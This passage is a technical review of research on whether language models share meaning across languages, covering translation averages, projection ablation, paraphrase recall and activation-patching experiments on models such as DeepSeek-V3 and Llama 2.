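*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (Leino and Tiedemann, 2026) compares four trained English–Finnish models with an untrained one. Translations had higher cosine similarity than random pairs even in the untrained model, which can't represent meaning. Shared tokens such as names are a likely reason. On a measure based on correlations, the trained models scored about 0.7 in the middle layers, well above both the untrained model and shuffled pairs,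 so training does increase the agreement between translations. Shared tokens are also unlikely to be the main cause of the agreement in DeepSeek-V3, because they should matter most in the first layers, where agreement was weak.

English paraphrases show a similar rise. In the 2026 sentence experiments, Acevedo and colleagues found that similarity between paraphrases was low in early layers and high in central ones, and clearly dropped only at the last layer. Random pairs had zero similarity throughout.

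In the NLLB encoder, similarity between translations peaked much later. It rose from an average of 0.35 in the first layer to 0.86 in the eleventh of twelve, then fell to 0.80. The encoder doesn't have to produce the next word itself, so its last layers don't have to restore as much language-specific detail. The final drop came mostly from pronouns and verbs.

### Matching neighbours without matching directions

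*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the peak in the middle. It uses artificial languages that share their upper, more abstract grammar rules but differ in their lower rules and vocabulary. To predict the next token, a model must work up from the words to the shared levels, then back down to the words of one language. The vectors for translations are therefore most alike halfway through the model. They never become identical, because the model must retain the language-specific details it will need on the way down.

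The same experiments show a limit of the evidence from neighbours. Two languages' sentences can be arranged in the same pattern but encoded along completely different directions, just as rotating a map leaves every distance on it unchanged. Doshi and colleagues tested for shared directions by training a simple classifier to read an abstract feature from one language's vectors, then applying it unchanged to the other's. The classifier worked when the model's training data included enough sentences that mixed the two languages. Without any such sentences it failed, however much data the model had seen, even though the neighbourhoods matched.

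Averaging requires translations to share directions, and Information Imbalance cannot detect whether they do. Cosine similarity after centring can, because it compares vectors entry by entry and would be near zero if the directions were not shared. The cosine values of 0.59 for words in NLLB and 0.67 for descriptions in InternVL are therefore better support for averaging than any match between neighbourhoods.

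The additive model leaves the most unexplained in the middle layers, where translations agree most. Punglia and colleagues found that its fit was worst at 51 to 67 percent of the language models' depth. At that depth, subtracting each language's mean vector removes less than half of the difference between two translations, so averaging has to reduce the rest.

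## Does removing the average remove a sentence's meaning?

If a translation average contains a sentence's meaning, removing that average from the English sentence's vector should make the sentence harder to match with an English paraphrase. Acevedo and colleagues tested this on about 2,000 sentences, in work for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML. They kept both the English original and the paraphrase out of the average, so any effect must come from something the English vectors share with those of the other six languages.

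Removing a sentence's average made it harder to match the sentence to its paraphrase, much more so than removing the average of an unrelated sentence. But in DeepSeek-V3, two-thirds of the sentences still had the right paraphrase among their three closest matches, so the average contains only part of what makes two paraphrases alike.

### The sentences

To build their dataset, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for grammatical templates, which are sequences of parts of speech, and then for sentences to fit each one. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" and "You could neatly arrange the items" both fit the template pronoun, modal verb, adverb, verb, determiner, plural noun. The researchers dropped templates with fewer than five sentences, which left 2,098 sentences of six to ten words in 96 templates.

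For each sentence, ChatGPT wrote a loose paraphrase with a different structure, such as "The rules must be followed with care". The researchers kept only pairs with a word overlap below 0.65, so a paraphrase could still reuse more than half of the words. Gemini and ChatGPT also wrote a "syntax twin" for each sentence, with the same template but an unrelated meaning. Twins had an average word overlap of only 0.1. The six translations are the ones described earlier, made from the English by language models.

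Averaging all the twins with the same template gives a syntax average, which should keep the grammar and lose the content, as in earlier work by Caucheteux and colleagues. It probably keeps other things too, because sentences with the same template have the same number of words, and all four twins that Acevedo and colleagues list for the rules sentence contain "the". "Syntax" is therefore as provisional a label for this average as "meaning" is for the translation average.

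The main experiments used DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The researchers repeated them on two much smaller models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b, and used Pythia-6.9b to follow how the averages develop during training.

### Removing one direction

Ablation by projection removes the part of a vector that lies along a chosen direction. For a sentence vector X and a translation average T, the formula is

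X⊥T = X − (X · T / |T|²) T

The fraction is the number by which T must be multiplied to come closest to X. Suppose X is (3, 4) and T is (2, 1). Then X · T is 10 and |T|² is 5, so the fraction is 2. Subtracting 2T, which is (4, 2), leaves (−1, 2). This remainder is perpendicular to T, since −1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 0. The removed part has a squared length of 20, which is 80 percent of X's squared length of 25. Using (4, 2) as T would leave the same remainder, because only the direction of T matters.

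A real hidden state has thousands of entries, and the ablation removes a single direction from it. That direction differs from sentence to sentence: the rules sentence and its paraphrase both lose the average of the rules translations, while a sentence about a fox loses the average of the fox translations. For the mismatched control, the researchers shuffled the averages so that each sentence lost the average belonging to an unrelated sentence. This control measures how much damage, if any, comes from removing just any translation average.

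Subtracting T, instead of projecting it out, can create similarity that wasn't there. Suppose the sentence's vector is (1, 0, 0), its paraphrase's is (0, 1, 0) and T is (0, 0, 3). The two sentence vectors have a cosine similarity of 0, and neither has any component along T, so projecting out T leaves them unchanged. Subtracting T turns them into (1, 0, −3) and (0, 1, −3), which have a similarity of 0.9 only because both now contain −T.

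Acevedo and colleagues subtracted the vector of a Spanish translation from both members of each pair of English paraphrases. In the first layers, where the English vectors had almost no component along the Spanish one, this made the paraphrases look far more alike. Subtracting the full translation average had a similar but smaller effect.

### Comparing neighbourhoods

The researchers' main measure of similarity is the Information Imbalance, which Acevedo and colleagues used in 2025. It compares the neighbourhoods of a sentence and its paraphrase instead of comparing the two directly. Suppose that, among the original sentences, the nearest neighbour of the rules sentence is one about laws. If the model arranges sentences by meaning, the paraphrases of these two sentences should also be near each other.

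The researchers compute the imbalance in both directions and subtract the average of the two from 1:

similarity = 1 − [Δ(originals → paraphrases) + Δ(paraphrases → originals)] / 2

The similarity is close to 1 if the nearest neighbours match and about 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated.

A shared offset can affect this measure because the researchers scaled every vector to unit length before computing distances. The squared distance between unit vectors u and v is 2 − 2 cos(u, v), a relation that *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) also uses. Ranking by distance is therefore identical to ranking by cosine similarity, which a shared offset does affect. The researchers argue that the offset can't distort the measure because shifting all the vectors by the same amount doesn't change the distances between them, but that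 holds only for distances between the unscaled vectors.

### What happened to the paraphrases

Removing the translation averages strongly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, mostly in DeepSeek-V3's central layers, where similarity had been highest. Removing mismatched averages reduced it less. The pattern was the same whether the researchers averaged the last three tokens or joined them end to end. A good deal of similarity remained even in the central layers, and the researchers call the ablation "only partially successful".

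They also tested direct matching. For each original sentence, they ranked all the paraphrases by cosine similarity and counted how often the right one came in the top three, a score called recall@3. These are the best scores across all layers:

| Removed from the sentence | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7b | Gemma3-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Its own translation average | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
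| An unrelated translation average | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Its own syntax average | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| An unrelated syntax average | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

In DeepSeek-V3, removing the right translation average lowers performance by 19 percentage points, while removing a wrong one lowers it by 2. About 17 points of the drop therefore depend on something specific to the sentence. The figure is 22 points for Qwen2-7b and 11 for Gemma3-12b. This sentence-specific part may include more than meaning, because averaging also keeps any residuals that are correlated across the translations.

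Each score comes from a single run, so the researchers give no estimate of its variability. With about 2,000 sentences, a score of 0.85 would have a standard error of a little under 0.01 from sampling alone. The 19-point drop is far too large to be chance, but the 2-point drop in the control could be mostly noise.

### How much survives

Picking three paraphrases at random out of 2,000 would include the right one 0.15 percent of the time, so a recall of 0.66 is more than 400 times higher than chance. All three models keep roughly three-quarters of their original recall after the ablation, so removing the translation average leaves most of what identifies a paraphrase.

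The table may understate the loss in the layers that matter most. Each score is the best over all layers, and the best layer may differ before and after ablation. For example, recall could fall from 0.85 to 0.40 in a central layer while an earlier layer, where the translation average captures little, still reaches 0.66. The table would then show only a drop to 0.66. In the layer that originally scored 0.85, recall falls by at least 19 points and possibly much more.

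Another feature of the test instead exaggerates the loss. As the researchers describe it, they ablated only the original sentence, not the paraphrases. The ablated sentence has no component along T, so the part of the right paraphrase that lies along T can't add to their dot product. It still adds to the paraphrase's length, which lowers the cosine similarity. If 30 percent of the paraphrase's squared length lies along T, the similarity is √0.7, or about 0.84, times what it would be if the researchers had ablated both sentences. Wrong paraphrases have little or no component along T, so their similarity falls much less. The test may therefore fail to match some sentences with their paraphrases even though the remaining parts of the two vectors still match.

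These two effects push the estimate in opposite directions, and the published scores aren't enough to correct for either. Scores for each layer, with both members of the pair ablated, would show how much the ablation reduces recall.

### Shared words

The matches that survive must come from something other than the removed direction. In the additive model, part of it would be leftover meaning, since a noisy average doesn't point exactly along the meaning part. The rest could be specific to English. A sentence and its paraphrase are both in English and often share words, few or none of which appear in the six translations. For example, the rules sentence and its paraphrase both contain "the", "rules" and "must".

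Rizwan, Haider and colleagues provide evidence that shared words strongly influence how close the representations of two sentences are. They used sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses many of the original's words but has a different meaning. A model succeeded if its representations of the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to that of the distractor. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 showed some failures at every depth, though fewer in later layers. Even models trained specifically to judge similarity of meaning often failed when the distractor changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

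The recall test of Acevedo and colleagues didn't include distractors like these. To find the paraphrase of "We must carefully observe the rules", a model only has to tell it apart from sentences about other things, not from one such as "The rules must carefully observe us". A single shared noun may be enough to find it. A baseline recall of 0.85 is therefore weak evidence that the vectors represent a sentence's full meaning, and a recall of 0.66 after ablation is weak evidence that most of that meaning survived.

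Shared words can't fully explain the similarity between paraphrases. Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to identify each input token from its hidden state. This was easy in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle of the network. If shared words alone made paraphrases similar, their similarity in DeepSeek-V3 should be highest in the early layers, but it is lowest there. The classifier result doesn't rule out an influence from words in the central layers, though, because distractors fooled the models most often in those layers.

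The two sets of experiments conflict on what the middle of a network contains. Acevedo and colleagues describe a "semantic core" in the inner layers, whereas Rizwan and colleagues found that performance on many tests of meaning dipped at around 40 to 60 percent of a model's depth and recovered later. Part of the conflict may be due to differences between models. In Gemma3-12b, paraphrase similarity peaked much earlier than in DeepSeek-V3 and then fell to its lowest point, a dip that neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Qwen2-7b showed.

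The published experiments include no control made only from English, which would help to separate meaning from shared words. A researcher could write six more English paraphrases of each sentence, average their vectors without the paraphrase used for testing, and remove that average instead of the average across translations. If recall fell to about 0.66 again, translating would have added nothing to this test. If it fell much further, the difference would show how much English paraphrases share beyond what the translations share.

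Acevedo and colleagues also ablated recorded vectors rather than intervening while a model was generating text, so their results don't show whether the model uses what they removed. They expect their averages could steer a model towards or away from particular meanings, but leave this to future work.

### Does the grammar stay?

Acevedo and colleagues tested whether removing the translation average also removes information about a sentence's grammar, as it should if the average contained a bit of everything about the sentence. They trained a linear classifier on the syntax twins to identify which of the 96 templates a sentence follows, then tested it on the originals. Its accuracy was 85 percent in DeepSeek-V3, 82 percent in Qwen2-7b, and 86 percent in Gemma3-12b, and removing the translation averages didn't change these figures.

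The similarity between a sentence and its syntax twin, measured by neighbourhoods, also stayed largely intact, dropping about as much as in the mismatched control. This is weaker evidence than the classifier result because the researchers removed the same translation average from both sentences. The twin has a different meaning and no translations of its own, so the average removed from it came from a different sentence's translations and left the twin's meaning in place.

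The pooling method may also have helped preserve the grammar. Both tests joined the vectors of the last three tokens end to end because this shows syntax more clearly, but translation averages account for less of a joined vector than of an averaged one. The ablation still reduced paraphrase similarity in joined vectors, so it did remove something. A test on averaged vectors, where the ablation can remove the most, would have been stronger evidence.

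Removing the syntax averages lowered the classifier's accuracy from 0.85 to 0.10 in DeepSeek-V3 and to 0.01 in the other two models, about what random guessing among 96 templates would give. Removing unrelated syntax averages lowered it only to between 0.78 and 0.81.

The sentence's vector may still contain plenty of grammatical information that a new classifier could learn to use, even though this result looks like near-total erasure of syntax. The ablation depends on knowing the right answer, because it removes from each sentence the average of the template that the classifier is supposed to name. Suppose a classifier scores each template by how far the sentence's vector points along that template's average. The ablation sets the right template's score to zero and leaves the other 95 mostly as they were. Some of those will be positive, so the classifier picks a wrong template.

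A stricter standard, linear guardedness, requires that no linear classifier can recover the information. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes several methods that aim for this, including one that trains a classifier, removes the directions it relies on, and repeats with a new classifier until none succeeds. Acevedo and colleagues trained their classifier only once, on intact vectors, so their result doesn't meet this standard. The same reservation applies to meaning, and there, removing the average left most of the recall in place even on the weaker test.

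### Two measures that disagree

Removing syntax made paraphrases significantly less similar by the neighbourhood measure, especially in the central layers, and the drop was larger than in the mismatched control. However, paraphrases became easier to find by direct matching. Recall rose from 0.85 to 0.90 in DeepSeek-V3, from 0.55 to 0.64 in Gemma3-12b, and by one point in Qwen2-7b. Removing unrelated syntax averages produced no such gain.

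Acevedo and colleagues suggest that similarity falls because syntax carries information that matters for meaning, such as the position of each noun relative to the verb. Removing syntax would then also remove some meaning, while removing meaning would leave the syntax intact. This is plausible for a sentence like "the dog bit the man". But if removing syntax destroyed much meaning, the right paraphrase should have become harder to find, and it did not.

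The two results are compatible if part of the neighbourhood similarity came from grammar. ChatGPT had to give each paraphrase a different structure from its original. If it usually turned passive sentences into active ones, for example, originals with similar grammar would have paraphrases with similar grammar too. The originals and paraphrases would then have similar neighbourhoods regardless of meaning, and removing the syntax averages would reduce that similarity.

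By contrast, grammar mostly hinders direct matching. The right paraphrase has a different structure by design, so an original's grammar makes it more similar to the wrong ones. This would explain why removing the grammar helped. Researchers could test this explanation by assigning each paraphrase's structure at random, so that an original's grammar no longer predicted its paraphrase's grammar.

Removing a sentence's syntax average is also unlikely to remove much of the meaning that its translation average captures. After centring, the two averages have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, so removing the direction of one takes away about 1 percent of the other's squared length.

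Other evidence for separate directions comes from a method that learns the directions instead of computing them from averages. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained a linear map to split a sentence's vector into a syntax part, a meaning part and a remainder. Training required paraphrases to have close meaning parts and sentences with the same template to have close syntax parts. They tested small English models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

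Each part was much better than the other at finding its own kind of match. In one set of results, with an invertible map that could distort the vector only to a limited degree, the meaning part found the grammatical match only 6 percent as often as the syntax part did, and the syntax part found the paraphrase about a third as often as the meaning part did. Sorting the vector's entries into two groups, without mixing them, separated syntax and meaning far less well. Syntax and meaning therefore seem to occupy different directions, but not different entries of the vector.

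This supports the idea that linear operations can separate syntax from meaning, and gives each of them a subspace instead of one direction per sentence. It doesn't resolve the problem of shared words, because the paraphrases in the data often share many tokens. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the good separation of meaning "not entirely surprising". They find the syntax result more striking, since sentences with the same template share few words.

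### How much of the vector the averages cover

Acevedo and colleagues also measured how much of each English vector lies along the averages. The share for a translation average is the squared cosine similarity between X and T, which was 80 percent in the example above. In DeepSeek-V3's central layers, the translation and syntax averages together accounted for at most about 40 percent of the vector. The syntax average accounted for more in the first layers, and the translation average for more in the central ones.

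Two random directions out of thousands would cover well under 1 percent of the vector, so 40 percent is a lot, but it still leaves most of the vector unexplained. Acevedo and colleagues consider it more plausible that their averages capture syntax and meaning incompletely than that the remainder has nothing to do with either.

The figure is also lower than we would expect from the similarity between translations in other models. If the English sentence and its six translations all had a centred similarity of 0.67 to one another, like the image descriptions in InternVL, the translation average alone would cover about 62 percent of the English vector. The gap may arise because DeepSeek-V3 is a different model and the sentences here are much shorter, but the way the researchers centred their vectors could also account for some of it.

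Centring the translation averages with the mean of the English originals, as they did, leaves a constant offset d in every average: the mean language vector of the six languages minus the English one. In the additive model, the two centred vectors are then

X = m + r

T = m + r̄ + d

where m is the meaning part, r is the English residual and r̄ is the average residual of the six translations. Assuming that these parts are perpendicular to one another, the share of X that lies along T is

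share = |m|⁴ / [(|m|² + |r|²)(|m|² + |r̄|² + |d|²)]

A longer offset makes the denominator larger and the share smaller. Mathewson's variance shares for single words give an idea of how large this effect could be: 44.7 for meaning, 29.6 for the residual and 25.7 for the language vectors. If both residuals and language vectors are uncorrelated across languages, averaging six languages leaves a residual of 4.9 and an offset with a squared length of about 30. The share would then be 54 percent with correct centring and 34 percent with the offset left in.

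The offset would also make the ablation remove less meaning. With these numbers, the ablation would remove 90 percent of m with correct centring but only 56 percent with the offset, because T would point partly in a direction unrelated to the sentence. Comparing against the mismatched averages can't recover the part of the effect that the offset masks, because they contain the same offset. Subtracting the mean of the translation averages instead would remove d, and would probably make the ablation look more effective than it does in the published scores.

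Centring raises a different problem for the neighbourhood curves. The paper's appendix describes centring for the recall test, the classifier and the shares of squared length, but for the curves it relies on the argument that a shared offset doesn't affect distances. If the researchers didn't centre the vectors for the curves, the projection could be wrong.

The earlier example shows why if we add a shared offset of 10 as a fourth entry in each vector. The sentence becomes (1, 0, 0, 10), the paraphrase (0, 1, 0, 10) and T (0, 0, 3, 10). The sentence and the paraphrase still have only the offset in common, but it now makes up most of every vector, so the projection subtracts 0.92 times T from each. This leaves (1, 0, −2.75, 0.83) and (0, 1, −2.75, 0.83), which have a similarity of 0.89. Most of that similarity comes from the shared −2.75, which is the same false similarity that projection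 was supposed to avoid.

Removing the same unrelated average from both members of a pair could add false similarity in the same way. If the mismatched control did this, it would look less harmful than it is, and the gap between the two curves would be too wide. This might be a large problem in the central layers, but it can't be in the first layers, where the researchers found that English vectors had almost no component along the Spanish ones. The recall test is safer evidence, because it used centred vectors and still showed a much larger effect for the right average than for a wrong one.

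### Which comes first in training

The developers of Pythia-6.9b released copies of the model saved at many points during training, so researchers can track how the averages develop. Acevedo and colleagues found that the syntax averages covered up to about half of the squared length very early in training. The share covered by translation averages grew gradually and much later, mainly in the central layers. The researchers take this as further evidence that the model encodes syntax and meaning separately.

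The order fits the intuition that a model learns which kinds of words follow one another before it learns what sentences mean. But part of the early peak may come from simpler similarities between sentences with the same template, such as common words like "the" in the same positions.

The translation averages may rise late because Pythia was late to learn the six languages, rather than late to learn meaning. Pythia doesn't officially support these languages, and the researchers suspect that it learned them from foreign text that slipped into its training data. Until the model can read Turkish or Arabic, it can't place a translation in either language near the English original, however well it represents the meaning of the English. Averaging English paraphrases at the same stages of training would distinguish between the two explanations, because it doesn't require the model to know any other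 language.

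## Can a model use an averaged concept as if it had read the word?

Dumas and colleagues inserted translation averages for single words into a running model, in work posted in 2024 and published at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2025. Llama 2 7B translated the averaged concepts and gave the right word a higher probability than when the concept came from one language pair. This is good evidence that a model can use an average, but weaker evidence for their further conclusion that the model represents concepts independently of language.

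### Activation patching

Activation patching means copying hidden states from one run of a model into another and observing how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the question of how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
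2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt, the source, and save its hidden states.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, the target, but overwrite the hidden state at a chosen layer and token with the saved one.
4. Let the model finish, and check how the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" have changed.
5. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

If "Paris" becomes much more likely, the copied state was enough to change the landmark. That doesn't show that the model needs this state, because it may be able to reach the same answer in other ways.

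The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Both of these prompts are in English and ask for a location, so swapping their hidden states can't reveal where the model stores the language or the kind of answer requested. Copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead show where it stores the language. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a result holds only for the kinds of prompts tested.

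### The translation prompt

Dumas and colleagues used a word-translation prompt from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024). The prompt gives five words with their translations, then a sixth word without one. An English-to-French prompt contains lines such as *English: "ant" - Français: "fourmi"* and ends with *English: "cloud" - Français: "* for the model to complete with the French word.

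The score is the probability of the answer's first token, which for "nuage" is "nu". Many concepts have several good translations, so the researchers looked up the translations in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, and added the probabilities of all their first tokens. For SHOP in French, they accepted "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique". They also left out pairs of concepts whose words could start with the same token. The score doesn't measure whether the model would finish the word correctly.

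Wendler and colleagues had used this kind of prompt to read hidden states without changing them. They applied the model's final output step to its middle layers, a method called the logit lens. When Llama 2 translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers gave "flower" before the later ones gave the Chinese word. English made up 89.70 percent of the model's training data, and Chinese made up 0.13 percent. The researchers concluded that the model works in a "concept space" that lies closer to English than to other languages, rather than translating everything into English first. But the logit lens only reads a hidden state, so it can't show how the model uses that state.

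### Output language first, then the concept

In their first experiment, Dumas and colleagues paired a source prompt for translating one concept (BOOK, in their example) from German to Italian with a target prompt for translating another (LEMON) from French to Chinese. They copied the hidden state of the source prompt's last token, the open quotation mark, into the same position in the target prompt, one layer at a time. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, which they number from 0 to 31.

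| Layer patched | Likely answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬 | LEMON | Chinese |
| 12 to about 16 | limone | LEMON | Italian |
| About 16 to 31 | libro | BOOK | Italian |

Patching an early layer changes nothing, because the last token doesn't yet hold any information specific to the translation. To check this, the researchers copied hidden states from prompts with the same layout but random words in random languages, and the model still gave the right answer up to layer 11. From layer 12, the copied state specifies Italian as the output language but doesn't yet contain the concept, so the model takes LEMON from the target prompt and writes it in Italian. From about layer 16, the copied state also contains BOOK.

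The model therefore determines the output language before the concept. The two steps seem to overlap more in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, where the Italian word for the target concept was less likely in the layers between the two steps.

The order may depend on the task. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) reports that when the model XGLM recalls a fact, the last token first encodes which relation the prompt asks about, then the language, and finally the answer. Dumas and colleagues describe this as the opposite of the order they found. The two results conflict only partly, because in both tasks the model determines the language before the answer.

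"Language" in this experiment means the language the model should write in. Even if the model handles this output language separately, the German word "Buch" could still have a different hidden state from the Spanish "libro". Averaging across translations is supposed to remove that difference, which comes from the input language, so the researchers needed another test.

### Two hypotheses

Dumas and colleagues considered two explanations. Under the independence hypothesis, the model represents BOOK the same way whatever the input language, and needs only one circuit per output language to express it. Under the entanglement hypothesis, the model represents "German BOOK" and "Spanish BOOK" differently, and needs a separate circuit for each pair of input and output languages. Ten languages would then require 90 circuits instead of ten.

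They first checked a prediction that both hypotheses make. This time they copied the hidden states of the last token of the word itself, "Buch", over those of the French word for lemon. They patched a starting layer and every later one, because the concept reaches the end of the prompt over several layers, roughly 16 to 20. If the patch began at any layer from 0 to 15, the model answered with the Chinese word for book. If it began later, the model answered with the Chinese word for lemon, because that concept had already reached the end of the prompt.

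The source prompt was for translation into Italian, but the model answered in Chinese, so the researchers had changed the concept without changing the output language. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found the same separation on the same data by transferring only the outputs of certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. For the 80 heads most involved in copying whole words, transferring outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one made Llama 2 7B write the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese. Transferring the outputs of heads that convey the task instead changed the output language but not the concept.

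None of these results distinguishes between the hypotheses. If concepts are entangled with their input language, the model could still recognise "German BOOK" and send it through a German-to-Chinese circuit.

The researchers used averaging to test the independence hypothesis against the entanglement hypothesis. If independence holds, averaging over input languages preserves the shared concept vector, as in the additive model. If entanglement holds, there is no shared vector to preserve, and the researchers expected the languages to interfere with one another, making the right answer less likely.

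### Inserting the average

For each concept, the researchers ran five source prompts. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. At each layer, they averaged the five hidden states of the word's last token and inserted the mean into the French-to-Chinese prompt.

The right Chinese word became more likely than with the single German-to-Italian source. Dumas and colleagues plot the result across the layers, with 95 percent confidence intervals, but don't state the size of the gain. They found the same improvement in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, which was trained specifically to be multilingual. They concluded that all these models represent concepts independently of language.

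The gain from averaging depends on using different language pairs rather than on smoothing out the influence of the example words in each prompt. When the researchers averaged the representation of "Buch" over five German-to-Italian prompts with different examples, the probability of the right word did not rise.

The additive model predicts this outcome. All five prompts contain the same German word, so its interaction residual, the part specific to that concept in German, is about the same in each. Averaging over the prompts therefore can't reduce the residual the way averaging over languages can.

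Dumas and colleagues explain the gain slightly differently. They suggest a model maps the word to the correct concept vector in some languages but not in others, and that averaging acts like a "majority voting mechanism". More prompts in one language don't help, because the model maps the word the same way each time.

### Writing a definition

Translating a single noun requires little more than looking it up, and the score covers only one token, so the researchers also tested whether a model could write a definition of an averaged concept. The target prompt gave a few words with definitions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and ended with a word to define. They replaced that word's hidden states at every layer with an average for a different concept.

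They made one set of averages from translation prompts and another from definition prompts in several languages. As comparisons, they used:

- a definition from BabelNet;
- the model's own definition when the prompt contained the right word in the target language;
- the model's definition when the prompt contained the word in a foreign language;
- the word alone, without a definition.

A separate model converted each definition into a vector. The score was the similarity between the generated definition's vector and the mean vector of BabelNet's definitions for the concept. For comparison, the researchers also measured similarity to the definitions of other concepts.

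The definitions written from averages scored about as well as those written from the actual word, or slightly better. Averages from translation prompts and from definition prompts worked about equally well, so the model seems to form similar representations in both tasks. The same trends appeared in Aya 23 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

The experiment shows that a model can use an average for more than picking one word. The listed comparisons don't include patching a hidden state from just one language, so the experiment doesn't establish whether averaging helped. The score is also fairly lenient, because it mostly measures whether a definition is about the right thing. The scoring model is designed to give translations similar vectors, so a good definition in the wrong language might still score well.

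### A Chinese word in the average

In the main translation experiment, Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the output language. One-fifth of the average therefore came from the model reading the Chinese word for book, and the model then had to write that word. The replications on other models used the same languages.

This weakens the comparison with the German source, which contained no Chinese. If the entanglement hypothesis is right, an average that includes "Chinese BOOK" could raise the probability of the Chinese answer even if the languages share no concept. The single-language control doesn't rule this out, because it contained no Chinese either.

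Some of the definition runs avoid the problem because the model wrote in English and none of the averages included the English word. In these runs, the translation prompts supplied the word in German, Dutch, Chinese and Russian, and the definition prompts supplied it in Italian, Finnish, Spanish and Korean.

The French run has a different flaw. Its translation prompts all had English as the input language and differed only in output language. The researchers took the hidden state at the input word, so they averaged hidden states for the same English word in different prompts. Only the definition prompts, in Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish, produced an average across translations.

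In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) ran a similar translation experiment on Gemma 2 9B. They averaged the model's representations of words from several Indian languages and inserted the mean into a prompt that asked for Italian. The probability of the right Italian word was almost the same whether the source words were in their native scripts or in Roman letters. This suggests that the model's concept vectors depend little on script. However, all the source prompts also asked for Italian, and the experiment compared scripts and did not measure what averaging adds.

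A cleaner design leaves both languages of the target prompt out of the average, as Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) later did in *When Meanings Meet*.

### Which languages carry the result

The gain from averaging could come from a few languages that the model knows well. Suppose Llama 2 represents a concept poorly from its German word but well from its Spanish and Dutch ones. An average over all three would then work better than the German vector alone because the two good vectors outweigh the bad one, even if no language-specific information had cancelled out.

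The average may have done better only because it included a better language. The published comparison can't rule this out, because its single source was always German to Italian. A stronger comparison would also patch each of the five sources separately. If the average beat the best of them, including a better language wouldn't fully explain its advantage. If it beat only the weaker ones, choosing the best language would work just as well.

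The average could also favour English even if none of the averaged words are English. Wendler and colleagues found that the middle layers of Llama 2 lean towards English, so the average might be roughly an English vector. If so, "language-agnostic", the term Dumas and colleagues use, would be a misleading description of it.

### Entangled concepts could survive averaging

The argument for independence assumes that entangled concepts would fail when averaged. But a model may treat the average of neighbouring vectors like any of the originals, even if the concepts are entangled.

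Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) provide evidence in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* that networks can often process an averaged representation as if it came from a real input. They took pairs of inputs that a network assigned to the same class, picked ten evenly spaced points on the line between their hidden vectors, and ran the rest of the network from each point. If every point keeps the same class, the region for that class is convex, so the average of any points in the region also lies in it. They found approximately convex regions in networks for images, audio, human movement and text. Their text model sorted newsgroup posts by topic, which is a much coarser task than choosing a translation, but the same geometry would let a model translate an average of entangled vectors.

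Averaging could work even if the vectors lie far apart. Suppose Llama 2 used a separate circuit to translate each of the five input languages into Chinese, and each circuit responded only to its own language's part of the average. Each circuit would get a fifth of its usual input, but all five would raise the score of the Chinese word for book. If the circuits were linear, that word's total score would equal the mean of the scores it gets from the five languages separately.

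The probability of the right answer could even rise. A model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Suppose there are three possible answers and two source languages, each of which makes a different wrong answer look as good as the right one:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | Probability of right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
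| Language 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.79 |

Averaging raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.79 because the languages agree on the right answer and disagree on the wrong ones. The calculation doesn't require the languages to share a concept vector. When the scores depend linearly on the hidden state, an answer's log-probability at the averaged hidden state is at least as high as the average of its log-probabilities in the separate languages.

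Real models aren't linear, so entangled languages might still interfere. But the experiment didn't measure how much interference entanglement would cause, so a higher probability can't rule out entanglement. The result does count against a version of the entanglement hypothesis in which the languages' representations are far apart and mixing them disrupts the circuits that read them.

### Changing two things at once

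If the concept and the output language are independent, changing the concept should also have the same effect in every output language. In separate experiments, Dumas and colleagues changed the output language by patching the end of the prompt and changed the concept by patching the word.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one place at a time generally can't reveal whether the effect of one change depends on another. To test for this, a researcher has to make both changes in the same run. For example, they could insert BOOK at the word and Italian at the end of the prompt, then compare the effect of inserting BOOK with its effect when the output language is still Chinese.

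Separate tests aren't always misleading, because the interaction between components can be small enough to ignore. Kadu and colleagues ran a combined test on a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 that identifies which person a sentence refers to. In the median run, changing an earlier component altered the effect of a later one by only 2.62 percent of its typical size. They consider this result exploratory, and it provides little evidence about translation.

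### Is the average like a word the model has read?

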